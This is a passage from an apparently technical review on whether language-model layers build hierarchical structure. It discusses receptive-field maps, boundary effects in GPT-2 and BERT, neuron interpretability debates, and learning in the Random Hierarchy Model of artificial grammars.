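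Alleman, Mamou and colleagues found a similar pattern by moving words instead of replacing them in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021). They worked mainly with BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences in both directions, and cut each sentence into pieces of one to seven words, which they then shuffled. Shuffling larger pieces keeps more of each word's immediate surroundings intact, so it should disturb only states that depend on a wider context.

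Alleman and colleagues put the shuffled text's states back in the original word order before comparing them with the states from the unshuffled text, so the comparison measures how each word's state changed, not just where the word went. Shuffling single words distorted the states from the early layers onwards, while shuffling larger pieces left the early layers almost unchanged and distorted only deeper ones. In untrained models, the distortion was the same in every layer.

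In both studies, the trained models' deeper layers depended on a wider context. The shuffling test covers only differences within a sentence, while the word-swap windows extend over hundreds of words. Both results could occur even if the widening context didn't follow the boundaries of constituents such as phrases and clauses.

### Sentence and phrase boundaries

To test for boundaries, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and again removed the punctuation and capitals. They used only words that are single tokens in GPT-2, because words at the ends of sentences tend to have slightly more tokens. They also balanced the swaps so that replacement words differed from the originals by the same average amount at every position.

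Let $\Theta[j,k]$ be the average change at position $j$ after a swap of word $k$. If $k$ is the first word of a sentence, the boundary measure compares its influence with that of the word just before it:

$$\delta[k] = \sum_{d=1}^{11}\big(\Theta[k+d,\,k] - \Theta[k+d-1,\,k-1]\big)$$

Both terms cover the same distances, but the first describes influence within a sentence and the second describes influence across the boundary. In the boat text without its full stops, the sum would start with the effect of "nobody" on "had", minus the effect of "leaked" on "nobody". A position-yoked window gives zero, because its influence depends only on distance.

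The measure stayed close to zero in the middle of sentences and in early layers. At sentence boundaries, its median rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed similar increases, while the untrained GPT-2 stayed near zero in every layer. Since there was no punctuation, the models must have detected the boundaries from the words. The 0.074 is a sum of differences in activity, not the proportion of influence that the boundary blocks. Skrill and Norman-Haignere say the late windows only partially follow the boundaries.

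The increase was similar for sentences of 8 and 36 words, so the model had not simply learned to divide text into blocks of a typical length. It also appeared with sequences of six-word noun phrases instead of sentences.

Joining unrelated sentences changes the subject at every boundary, which could by itself reduce the influence of earlier words. Skrill and Norman-Haignere therefore also tested 12-word sentences in their original context. The boundary effect remained and still grew with depth, but it was somewhat smaller. The researchers suggest that models combine more information across sentences that belong together. The smaller effect better reflects how the model handles ordinary text.

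Alleman and colleagues found evidence for boundaries inside sentences by swapping two stretches of a sentence that either were or were not complete phrases. In "The old boat leaked after the long winter", swapping the two noun phrases gives "The long winter leaked after the old boat". A control swap of the same length might exchange "old boat leaked" with "after the long", which breaks up the phrases. Across many sentences, swapping complete phrases distorted BERT's states less than the control swaps did, even for words that had not moved.

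They also swapped neighbouring words, to keep the distance in the text constant. Swapping "old" and "boat" stays within a phrase, whereas swapping "boat" and "leaked" crosses the boundary between the subject and the verb. The distortion increased with the number of phrase boundaries between the two words, and this relationship grew stronger in deeper layers.

Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often, which could explain the result without any phrase structure. Alleman and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of words was associated in text and controlled for it. Swaps across a phrase boundary still caused more distortion. Changes in attention explained only part of the effect.

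Phrase boundaries thus affect the states more than word distance alone would predict. The swaps of whole stretches are harder to interpret. Swapping complete phrases usually leaves a grammatical sentence, while the control often does not, so some of the extra distortion could be a general effect of disordered text.

### The missing paragraph effect

The common account predicts that still larger constituents matter in the upper layers. To test this, Skrill and Norman-Haignere had ChatGPT write texts of three paragraphs, each with three 12-word sentences. They calculated the boundary measure separately for breaks between paragraphs and breaks between sentences within a paragraph.

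GPT-2's windows changed no more at the end of a paragraph than at the end of an ordinary sentence. They should have changed more if GPT-2 treated paragraphs as larger units.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere caution that the generated texts did not always change topic clearly between paragraphs, which may have hidden a real effect. Each text was also only 108 words long, with two paragraph breaks. The texts had no layout or punctuation, so GPT-2 had to infer the breaks from the words, whereas Xiang's transformers received each token's paragraph number. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2 has no paragraph-level windows. The study found boundary effects for sentences and noun phrases, but no evidence of a paragraph level above them.

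A stronger test would use longer, human-written texts and compare paragraph breaks with equally large changes of topic inside paragraphs. It would also need larger models, since a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 may lack an ability that later models have.

### When deeper layers do not reach further

In some kinds of model, windows do not lengthen at every layer. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, studied wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, three 12-layer transformers that learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of the audio. They used derivatives to calculate how much of the influence on a state comes from the surrounding audio rather than from the 20-millisecond frame at the same position.

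The share from the surroundings rose until about layer 7 and then levelled off, and even in the upper layers it stayed below that of a six-layer transformer trained to identify individual speech sounds. When the researchers trained the six-layer design on different tasks, tracking pitch required the least context, identifying speech sounds required more, and identifying words required the most. As with Chi's transformers, reach depended on the training task, and having 12 layers does not guarantee that it extends to sentences.

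Meng and colleagues also found that the share from the surroundings increased with depth in an untrained transformer. This can fit with the flat windows of the untrained GPT-2 because the two measures capture different things. In an untrained transformer, attention spreads almost evenly over the text, so every layer mixes a little of every position into each state. The current position's share then shrinks with depth while the other positions keep roughly equal shares, which would produce both results. A growing share for the surroundings is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a hierarchy, and a map of a trained model needs to be compared with a map of an untrained one.

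In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) seem to have found the opposite of the usual pattern in newer language models. They examined GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They moved a ten-word window through eight texts, including the story Lerner's listeners heard, and calculated how much each position in a layer contributed to the prediction of the next word.

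In early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for roughly 30% to 40% of the contribution. Their share rose with depth in all four models until almost all of the contribution came from the final position, so deeper layers appear to be *more* local.

This happens because the method, like attention attribution, assigns credit to states within a layer, not to the original words. The model makes its prediction from the last layer's state at the final position, so the credit has to end up there. The result describes the route information takes to the prediction and does not contradict the lengthening windows in GPT-2 and LLaMA.

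Rahimi and colleagues also scrambled the words of a text and found almost the same profiles, with correlations above 0.99. They conclude that the profiles come from the model and not from linguistic structure. This does not rule out boundary effects, because sentence boundaries fall at every position in the ten-word window as it moves through a text, and averaging over all the windows would hide any effect of those boundaries. The averaged profile can still measure reach, but testing for boundary effects requires texts with known boundaries.

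### The order of processing, and the six claims

None of the maps so far establishes the order claim, because we can't tell from a longer window which level of constituent a layer represents. Brain recordings offer a different kind of evidence about order. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared language models with the brain activity of three people who listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They recorded this activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can follow changes within a fraction of a second.

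Researchers tested how well brain activity at each moment around a word's onset predicted the states of nine layers in each model. They then compared each layer's depth with the time at which the prediction was best. Across nine models, early layers matched earlier brain responses and deep layers matched later ones, with an average correlation of 0.99 between time and depth. Untrained models did not show this pattern.

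The correlation was much stronger in larger models and with more context. In Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, it was 0.44 for the smallest model, too weak to be statistically significant, and 0.96 for the largest. In a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. A map of one small model may therefore miss a pattern that appears in larger ones.

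Raugel and colleagues conclude that models and brains generate their representations in a similar order, but their measurements do not identify what those representations contain. They measure timing from the onset of a single word, so a late match need not involve a sentence or a paragraph. The shared order could run from a word's form to its meaning in context, rather than from smaller units of text to larger ones.

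Of the six claims, reach has the most support. Windows lengthened with depth in recurrent networks, a speech recogniser and several transformers, although in the speech transformers they levelled off around the middle layers. Boundary has partial support, for sentences and phrases but not for paragraphs, and the evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2023. The only evidence for order is indirect and comes from brain timing. Chien's results from disabling units are relevant to use, but they don't link it to a constituent.

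Identity and invariance remain untested by these maps, because a word swap measures only how *much* a state changes.

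## Why a receptive-field map cannot establish the mapping

A receptive-field map records how much a unit changes when one part of its input changes. Two units can have the same map even though one combines its inputs and the other does not. Suppose a text has three letters, each 0 or 1. One unit outputs their sum, and another outputs their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Flipping any letter in any text changes both the sum and the parity by exactly 1. A word-swap map averages the size of such changes, so it gives both units the same flat window, three letters wide.

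In the sum, each letter contributes the same amount whatever the other letters are, so the unit does not respond to particular combinations of letters. In parity, each letter's effect depends on the others. Changing a 0 to a 1 raises the output in some texts and lowers it in others, and someone who knows only two of the letters can only guess the output. Building words out of letters requires this kind of joint dependence, because the b in "boat" makes a word only together with the letters around it.

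Changing two letters at once separates the two units. With the third letter held at 0, the mixed difference for the first two letters is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

It is zero if the effect of one letter does not depend on the other.

| First two letters | Sum | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −2 |

When the third letter is 1, the mixed difference for the sum is still 0, but for parity it becomes +2. Averaging over both values of the third letter would give 0 for parity too, so a researcher has to discard the sign before averaging. In real text, the test takes four runs for each pair of words: the original, one with each word swapped alone, and one with both swapped. A 600-word passage has 179,700 pairs, so in practice a researcher has to test a sample of them.

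### What the mixed difference leaves open

Most units in a neural network pass a sum through a non-linear function, so nearly all of them will have non-zero mixed differences, even before training. For example, a unit that outputs 1 if at least one of two letter inputs is 1 has a mixed difference of −1, although it only adds the inputs and caps the total at 1.

The test also doesn't show which constituent a unit encodes. A unit that is active only for 11 and a unit that is active only for 00 both have a mixed difference of 1, but the identity claim depends on which string activates the unit.

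The mixed difference also cannot show whether a unit is invariant to spelling. In a language where 01 and 10 are two spellings of one word, like "grey" and "gray", a unit that computes the parity of the two letters outputs 1 for both. A unit that outputs 2 for 01 and 0 for everything else treats the spellings as different words, yet both units have a mixed difference of −2. Telling them apart requires a synonym exchange, which replaces the parts of a constituent with other parts that make the same constituent.

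Testing letters in pairs may also miss interactions among three or more. For example, a unit that is active only for 111 has a mixed difference of 0 for the first two letters if the third is 0, and of 1 if the third is 1. The conference abstract *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling* reports that correlations among many tokens of natural language do not reduce to interactions between pairs of tokens. A unit that captures such correlations could depend on three or more words jointly.

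### Widening from the architecture alone

Even as evidence of reach, a widening map needs care. The effective field of a convolutional network grows with depth before any training, and something similar can happen in a transformer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly each position influences the last position in an untrained transformer with $H$ layers:

$$\rho(x) = w_0\,\delta(x-1) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_r\,\frac{(-\ln x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}, \qquad w_r = \binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r\,(1-\alpha)^{H-r}$$

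Here $x$ is the position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The share of each layer's output that comes from attention is $\alpha$, and the rest, $1-\alpha$, comes through the residual connection. The weight $w_r$ is the combined share of all routes that pass through attention in exactly $r$ layers. The term $\delta$ is a spike at the last token, and its weight $w_0$ is the share that bypasses attention in every layer. Untrained attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier text, so each pass through attention moves the influence further towards the beginning.

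The formula implies that the average distance of the influence is $1-(1-\alpha/2)^H$ of the text. If attention supplies 10% of each layer's output, this distance grows from 5% of the text after one layer to 46% after twelve, while the last token's direct share falls from 90% to 28%. The measured reach increases ninefold even though this network has learned nothing.

Other measures give a different picture of untrained models, since Skrill and Norman-Haignere found flat windows with a spike at the current word. They divide each curve by its value at the spike, so a smaller spike raises the rest of the curve. Suppose nine earlier words share equally the influence that the current word does not have. If the current word's share falls from 90% to 28%, each earlier word rises from about 1% of the spike to about 28%, even though the nine still have equal influence. Part of an apparent lengthening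 of the window can therefore come from the fading of the current word's residual copy. In layer 2 of the trained GPT-2, the exponential part of the curve drops to about 1% after a single word, so it may describe little more than this copy. One remedy is to compare curves from distance 1 onwards, and another is to map what a layer adds to the hidden state instead of the whole state.

Architecture also affects measured profiles. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) traced influence through the layers using attention weights and residual connections. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their estimates closely matched the measured influence of input tokens, with an average mismatch about 85% smaller than with attention alone or with a fixed residual share. Without assuming that layers build phrases or sentences, their theory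 predicts broad, often U-shaped profiles in which the first and last tokens have more influence than those in the middle.

Sliding-window attention produces a more local pattern. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out that an untrained layer with a 64-token window roughly averages the last 64 tokens. Adjacent positions share 63 of those tokens, so their states are similar, and the similarity falls steadily to zero at a distance of 64. With full attention, positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their tokens and are hard to tell apart. They measure the similarity between states, not the influence of an input, but a researcher could easily mistake the similarity of neighbouring states for a sign that they represent a shared phrase.

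### Correlations in text without a tree

Training adds another source of widening, because nearby words are usually more informative about each other than distant ones. A common way to quantify this is mutual information, the number of bits that one symbol provides about another:

$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, found that the mutual information between characters in English and French text fell roughly as a power law with distance. They proved that a Markov process, in which each symbol depends only on the current state, cannot produce this pattern, because its mutual information eventually falls exponentially or levels off at a constant.

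A context-free grammar can produce a power law because of the shape of its tree. If every symbol splits into two, letters 8 positions apart typically have a common ancestor three generations up, so the path between them through the tree has six steps. For letters 64 positions apart, the path has twelve steps. Information falls exponentially with the number of steps, but doubling the distance in the text adds only two steps. Each doubling therefore reduces the information by the same factor, as a power law requires.

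Lin and Tegmark's theorem states that some grammars produce power laws, not that every power law comes from a grammar, so it doesn't support treating the power-law part of GPT-2's windows as a sign of a tree. Their data are also less clear than their curves suggest, because they note that the long-range information seems to come mostly from poems in the French sample and from web-page markup in the Wikipedia sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduces the Wikipedia result but expresses doubt that the method reveals a power law in ordinary text.

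Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested the argument on the syntax trees of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The mutual information between parts of speech fell as a power law with distance in the text, but it also fell as a power law with distance in the tree, where the argument requires exponential decay. The argument also requires distance in the text to grow exponentially with distance in the tree, but text distance grew more slowly than linearly because English trees branch mostly to one side. The contents of two phrases remained related even when the researchers held the types of both phrases fixed, which a context-free grammar rules out. They found the same in Wikipedia articles and in Japanese.

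English sentences have tree structures, but these do not explain the power law in the way Lin and Tegmark proposed. The explanation could still hold for paragraphs and sections, but Nakaishi and colleagues could not test this because the available collections of texts with annotated discourse structure are too small.

A simple network shows how widening can arise with no tree at all. In each layer, a unit averages its own previous value with the current value from the layer below:

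$$y_t^{(l)} = \tfrac12\,y_{t-1}^{(l)} + \tfrac12\,y_t^{(l-1)}$$

The inputs that influence a unit are, on average, one position away in the first layer, four in the fourth and twelve in the twelfth. This pattern would be useful for any text whose topic drifts slowly, since recent words indicate the current topic and older ones confirm it. But every unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so all its mixed differences are zero, meaning that the effect of changing one input never depends on the others.

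Lin and Tegmark describe a long short-term memory network that would fit a tree better, and show that it approximates their grammar. In this network, the time a layer takes to forget grows by a constant factor from one layer to the next. A map of window lengths alone gives little reason to prefer the tree interpretation to the drifting average. Researchers can distinguish the two by training models on artificial text in which they control the tree and the correlations independently.

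### Averages, swaps and punctuation

Most maps average over many texts, and this can hide the very pattern that the boundary claim predicts. Imagine a unit that responds equally to every word of the current sentence and to nothing before it. If all sentences have 12 words, the word three places back belongs to the same sentence at nine positions out of 12. The average sensitivity at distance 3 is therefore 75% of the maximum, and at distance 6 it is 50%. If sentences instead end at random, with a probability of 1/12 after each word, the average window is

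$$\theta[\Delta] = \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{\Delta}$$

This is an exact exponential, the curve one might expect from a unit whose sensitivity decays at a constant rate regardless of sentence boundaries. The unit's window is entirely structure-yoked, but its average looks position-yoked. Recording the sensitivity separately for each pair of positions and aligning the texts by their boundaries, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere did in their boundary test, avoids this problem. Averages over units have the same weakness, since a small minority of units can lengthen a layer's mean window.

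Swapping words can make the text unnatural. Replacing "boat" with "because" in "The old boat leaked" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the change at "leaked" partly reflects a model's response to ungrammatical text. Replacing "boat" with "ship" keeps the sentence natural but may change the state very little. In their boundary test, Skrill and Norman-Haignere matched the size of the swaps but did not require likely words. They report similar results when they used likely words without matching swap size. This makes it less likely that the boundary effect comes from unnatural text, though neither procedure combines natural text with equal-sized swaps.

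Spaces offer the same shortcut as full stops. If a unit in a byte-level model clears its memory at every space, its window follows word edges perfectly, but it would do the same in "xqe vrt plok". Removing spaces and punctuation prevents this, but it produces text unlike most of the model's training data and may remove states that matter. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind mentions evidence that models sometimes summarise the sentiment of a clause at its comma, so deleting the comma would remove the position that holds the summary. Misplacing punctuation marks is a useful alternative. If a full stop in the middle of a sentence shortens the window as much as one at the end, the unit is responding to the mark rather than the sentence.

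### What a single unit stands for

Looking at the texts that activate a unit most can be misleading, though it is the obvious next step once a map has singled out a unit with, say, a sentence-length window. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked up the ten that produced the highest value in each chosen unit of the final layer.

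For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a collection of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the unit.

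Annotators who did not know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of units), and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction have something in common. Repeating the analysis on several collections, with random directions for comparison, exposes the illusion.

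In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers believed. The paper examines neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. It considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on how broadly one defines "one job".

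Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond to unrelated things. In many of those other cases, it was detecting that "boat" came next. The analysis tool missed this because it covered only the preceding text. Receptive-field maps of left-to-right models also cover only the preceding text, so they miss this kind of pattern too.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A map averaged over these two unrelated triggers would blend two windows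 that may have little to do with each other.

Other researchers dispute how far this goes. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*) described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*), in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but report that a model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they kept just the strongest 7.8% of activations in its specialised MLP blocks. With the same limit on error, inneratom-ai (2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*) tested 23 open models and found that Gemma 3 models need between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons. The share falls as the models grow, but the number of neurons needed rises about twentyfold from the smallest to the largest.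 testingthewaters (2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) argues that the choice of text affects how interpretable neurons look, as the BERT study also showed.

The BERT result and the newer ones do not directly conflict, because they concern different units. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single coordinates of BERT's hidden state, at the marker that opens each input. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into the shared hidden state but not into the MLP neurons. If that is right, maps of MLP neurons are safer to interpret than maps of hidden-state coordinates.

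Even a neuron with a single function need not correspond to a constituent, because that function may have no fixed level in the hierarchy. It may be to detect a topic, such as the *Titanic*, which can appear in a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph, or to predict something, such as that the next word is "John".

### Controls for a sound map

Four controls deal with most of these problems, although none of them separates the sum from the parity.

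Mapping an *untrained model* of the same design in the same way indicates how much widening the architecture produces by itself. Several untrained models are better than one, because their random weights differ. The comparison also gives a baseline for mixed differences, which non-linear functions produce even without training. It does not rule out an effect of correlations in the text, because an untrained model has not learned them.

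Repeating the measurement on the trained model with random tokens, which have no linguistic structure, fills part of that gap. Dawes and colleagues did this to separate the effect of the design from the statistics of language. Any widening that remains cannot come from constituents in the input. If the widening disappears, it may still have depended on ordinary correlations rather than a tree. Random sequences are also very unlike anything in the training data.

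In the *shuffled boundaries* control, the researcher moves the boundary labels but keeps the texts and measurements the same. In a text of five 12-word sentences, shifting every label by six words puts each one in the middle of a sentence. Repeating this with many random placements shows how large a boundary effect can be by chance. If a model receives the labels as input, as Xiang's did, the control must also include a model trained on random labels.

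*Matched distances* keep a researcher from mistaking nearness for structure. The researcher compares pairs of words inside a constituent with equally distant pairs that cross a constituent boundary, as Alleman and colleagues did with neighbouring words. A fair comparison also matches the pairs for number of tokens, size of the swap and how often the two words occur together.

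## Artificial languages with a known tree

It is often unclear which constituents of natural text a model should represent. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the grammar of an artificial language and generating the training texts from it, so that they know the tree above every letter. They can then change a single constituent and leave the rest of the text as it was, or remove the correlations without changing the tree.

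### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar has terminal symbols, which appear in the finished text, and nonterminal symbols, which stand for constituents and never appear in it. Each rule rewrites one nonterminal symbol as a sequence of symbols. A small grammar might rewrite a sentence as a noun phrase and a verb, and a noun phrase as "the", an adjective and a noun. With two adjectives ("old", "rusty"), two nouns ("boat", "ferry") and two verbs ("leaked", "sank"), it produces eight sentences, including "the old boat leaked". The tree of a sentence records which rules produced it.

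The grammar is context-free because a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the neighbouring symbols, so the noun can become "ferry" whichever verb follows. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, every rule also has a probability, so researchers can calculate how often any combination of words should occur. A model trained on the texts receives only the terminal symbols, so researchers also call the nonterminal symbols hidden symbols.

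### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues generated their 2023 data with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of very regular grammars. Each grammar has $L$ levels of rules, and every constituent has exactly $s$ parts, so every text has $s^L$ letters. Each level has its own $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equivalent spellings drawn at random. No two symbols may share a spelling, so $mv$ cannot exceed $v^s$, the number of possible sequences of $s$ symbols. Each text's tree has one of $n_c$ class labels at the top, and the network has to predict that label from the letters.

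The grammar below has $L=2$, $s=2$, $m=2$, $v=3$ and $n_c=2$. The letters a, b and c spell the words P, Q and R, and pairs of words form sentences of type X or Y.

| Symbol | First spelling | Second spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Word P | ab | ca |
| Word Q | bb | ac |
| Word R | cc | ba |
| Sentence type X | PQ | RP |
| Sentence type Y | QR | PP |

The words PQ form a sentence of type X. Spelling P as "ab" and Q as "ac" gives "abac", while using their other spellings, "ca" and "bb", gives "cabb". These two texts have the same type but differ in all four positions. The text "abab" differs from "abac" in only one letter, but it spells PP, which has type Y. Comparing the three texts letter by letter would group them wrongly, so a network needs to identify the words.

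### Synonym exchange

Different spellings of one symbol are synonyms, and a synonym exchange replaces one with another. A level-1 exchange changes the letters that spell each word, as in the change from "abac" to "cabb". A level-2 exchange changes the words that make up each constituent one level higher, for example from PQ to RP, and the letters change with them. Cagnetta and colleagues measure the effect on layer $k$ with the synonymic sensitivity:

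$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\big\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l\,x) \rVert^2 \big\rangle}{\big\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y) \rVert^2 \big\rangle}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the layer's state for text $x$, $P_l$ applies a random level-$l$ exchange throughout the text, and $y$ is another text from the same grammar. Angle brackets denote averages. The value is near 1 when a new spelling changes the state as much as a different text does, and near 0 when the spelling hardly affects the state but the state still differs between texts.

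A low value for words doesn't show that the layer represents words, because a layer that contained only the sentence type would also be unaffected by their spelling. A layer with $S_{k,1}$ near 0 and $S_{k,2}$ still high is more informative, because it has lost the letters but still distinguishes PQ from RP.

Convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers showed this pattern, becoming invariant to level-$l$ exchanges from layer $l+1$ up. In a grammar with three levels, for example, level-1 exchanges had little effect from the second layer up, level-2 from the third, and level-3 in the fourth. The invariance appeared at the same training-set size for every level, so these networks learned the levels together, though in different layers.

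This result is the closest so far to the common account, but part of it follows from the design. The filters had width $s$ and stride $s$, so the theoretical receptive field of a unit in layer $l$ was exactly one level-$l$ constituent. No unit could have represented a larger constituent in an earlier layer, but the invariance came from training.

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) explains why invariance appears one layer after the constituent first fits into the receptive field. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the letters, then applies a non-linear function. For the sum to be the same for all synonyms, the unit's $vs$ weights must satisfy $v(m-1)$ conditions. With $v=m=8$ and $s=2$, that is 56 conditions on 16 weights, which is generally impossible to satisfy. The next layer can give synonyms the same value because its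 inputs have already passed through the non-linear function.

### Learning the words by counting

Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed about

$$P^* \approx n_c\,m^L$$

training texts to bring their error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. With $n_c=m=v=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, this is 4,096 texts out of the 16.8 million that the grammar can produce. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible texts. Deep networks without local filters, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below, needed numbers similar to those of the convolutional networks. The filters that match the tree are therefore not what makes the task learnable.

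The explanation starts by counting how often each class occurs with each pair of letters in a given place. In the small grammar above, texts that begin with "ab" or "ca" have type X half the time. Texts that begin with "bb" or "ac" never do, and texts that begin with "cc" or "ba" always do. Synonyms have equal counts because the type depends on the word, not its spelling. Anyone with these counts could sort the six pairs into three words without seeing the rules.

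In larger grammars the differences are smaller, and a limited sample can hide them. A class leads to the pair in a given place through $L$ choices with $m$ options each. These $m^L$ routes are spread over $mv$ different pairs, so each pair gets $m^L/(mv)$ routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies around this average by a relative amount of about

$$\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}$$

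This variation is the signal that separates one word from another. Among $P$ training texts, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and have a given pair in that place. The relative sampling noise is therefore about

$$\left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, the number that the networks needed. Once a network has learned the words, the remaining problem is the same, but with one fewer level and stronger correlations, so the data needed to learn the words are also enough to learn the higher levels.

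Counting is only a model of what training does. Cagnetta and colleagues proved the link between counting and training for a single training step in a simplified two-layer network that receives one group of $s$ letters. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) later proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole hierarchy from texts and labels alone, with each layer learning a substitute for the rules of one level. This proof covers networks trained one layer at a time, but researchers normally train all layers together.

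Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the correlations. They chose rules under which every spelling occurs equally often in every class, at each position and level. The data kept its tree structure, and the networks' filters still matched it. But the networks' error stayed close to that of random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible texts, especially with more than two symbols per level. With $m=v=n_c=2$, this task is the parity problem. For a deep network to learn a hierarchy, the constituents must therefore also leave statistical traces that are detectable in short stretches of text.

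### A version with gaps

In the Random Hierarchy Model, every letter has a fixed place. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) relaxes this by adding blanks. In its Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, each symbol shares a slot with $s_0$ blanks and can take any of the $s_0+1$ places in it. The label depends on the symbols and their order, not on their exact positions.

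Adding blanks multiplied the number of training texts that convolutional networks needed by about $(s_0+1)^2$. In locally connected networks, which have the same receptive fields but separate weights at every position, the factor was $(s_0+1)^L$. With one blank per symbol ($s_0=1$) and six levels ($L=6$), the factors are 4 and 64. Tomasini and Wyart explain the factor for locally connected networks by the fact that a weight tied to one position receives a blank in most texts, but they have no explanation for the square in the factor for convolutional networks.

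The networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at the same training-set size. The counting argument predicts this, because all shifted and respelled versions of a word have the same correlation with the label. The result makes the theory somewhat more relevant to text, where words do not start at fixed positions. But each symbol still stays inside its own slot, so the constituents' boundaries do not move.

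### Predicting the last letter

Language models learn without class labels, so Cagnetta and Wyart trained networks to predict the last letter of a text from all the others. The last letter serves as the label because all spellings of a word have the same correlation with it.

These correlations weaken with distance in the tree. Two letters that first share an ancestor $h$ levels up have a typical squared correlation of

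$$\tilde C^2 \approx \frac{1-f}{v^3\,m^{2h-1}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

$f$ is the fraction of possible spellings that the grammar uses. If it uses all of them, every string is equally likely and there is nothing to learn. With $P$ texts, the squared sampling noise is about $1/(v^2P)$. To identify the hidden symbols at level $l$, a learner must detect correlations through an ancestor at level $l+1$, which takes about $vm^{2l+1}/(1-f)$ texts. The exponent $2l+1$ is the number of choices along the path through that ancestor, one at the ancestor itself and two at each of the $l$ levels below it.

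The prediction error of transformers and convolutional networks fell in steps as the training data grew, and at each step the network began to use a larger constituent. So the networks learned small constituents before large ones in this task, unlike in classification.

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that convolutional networks need less data for the higher levels, about $vm^{l+2}/(1-f)$ texts. The numbers below come from the two formulas, for 16 symbols per level with four spellings each. They leave out the factor $1/(1-f)$, which is 4/3 here.

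| Level of hidden symbol | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 16,384 |

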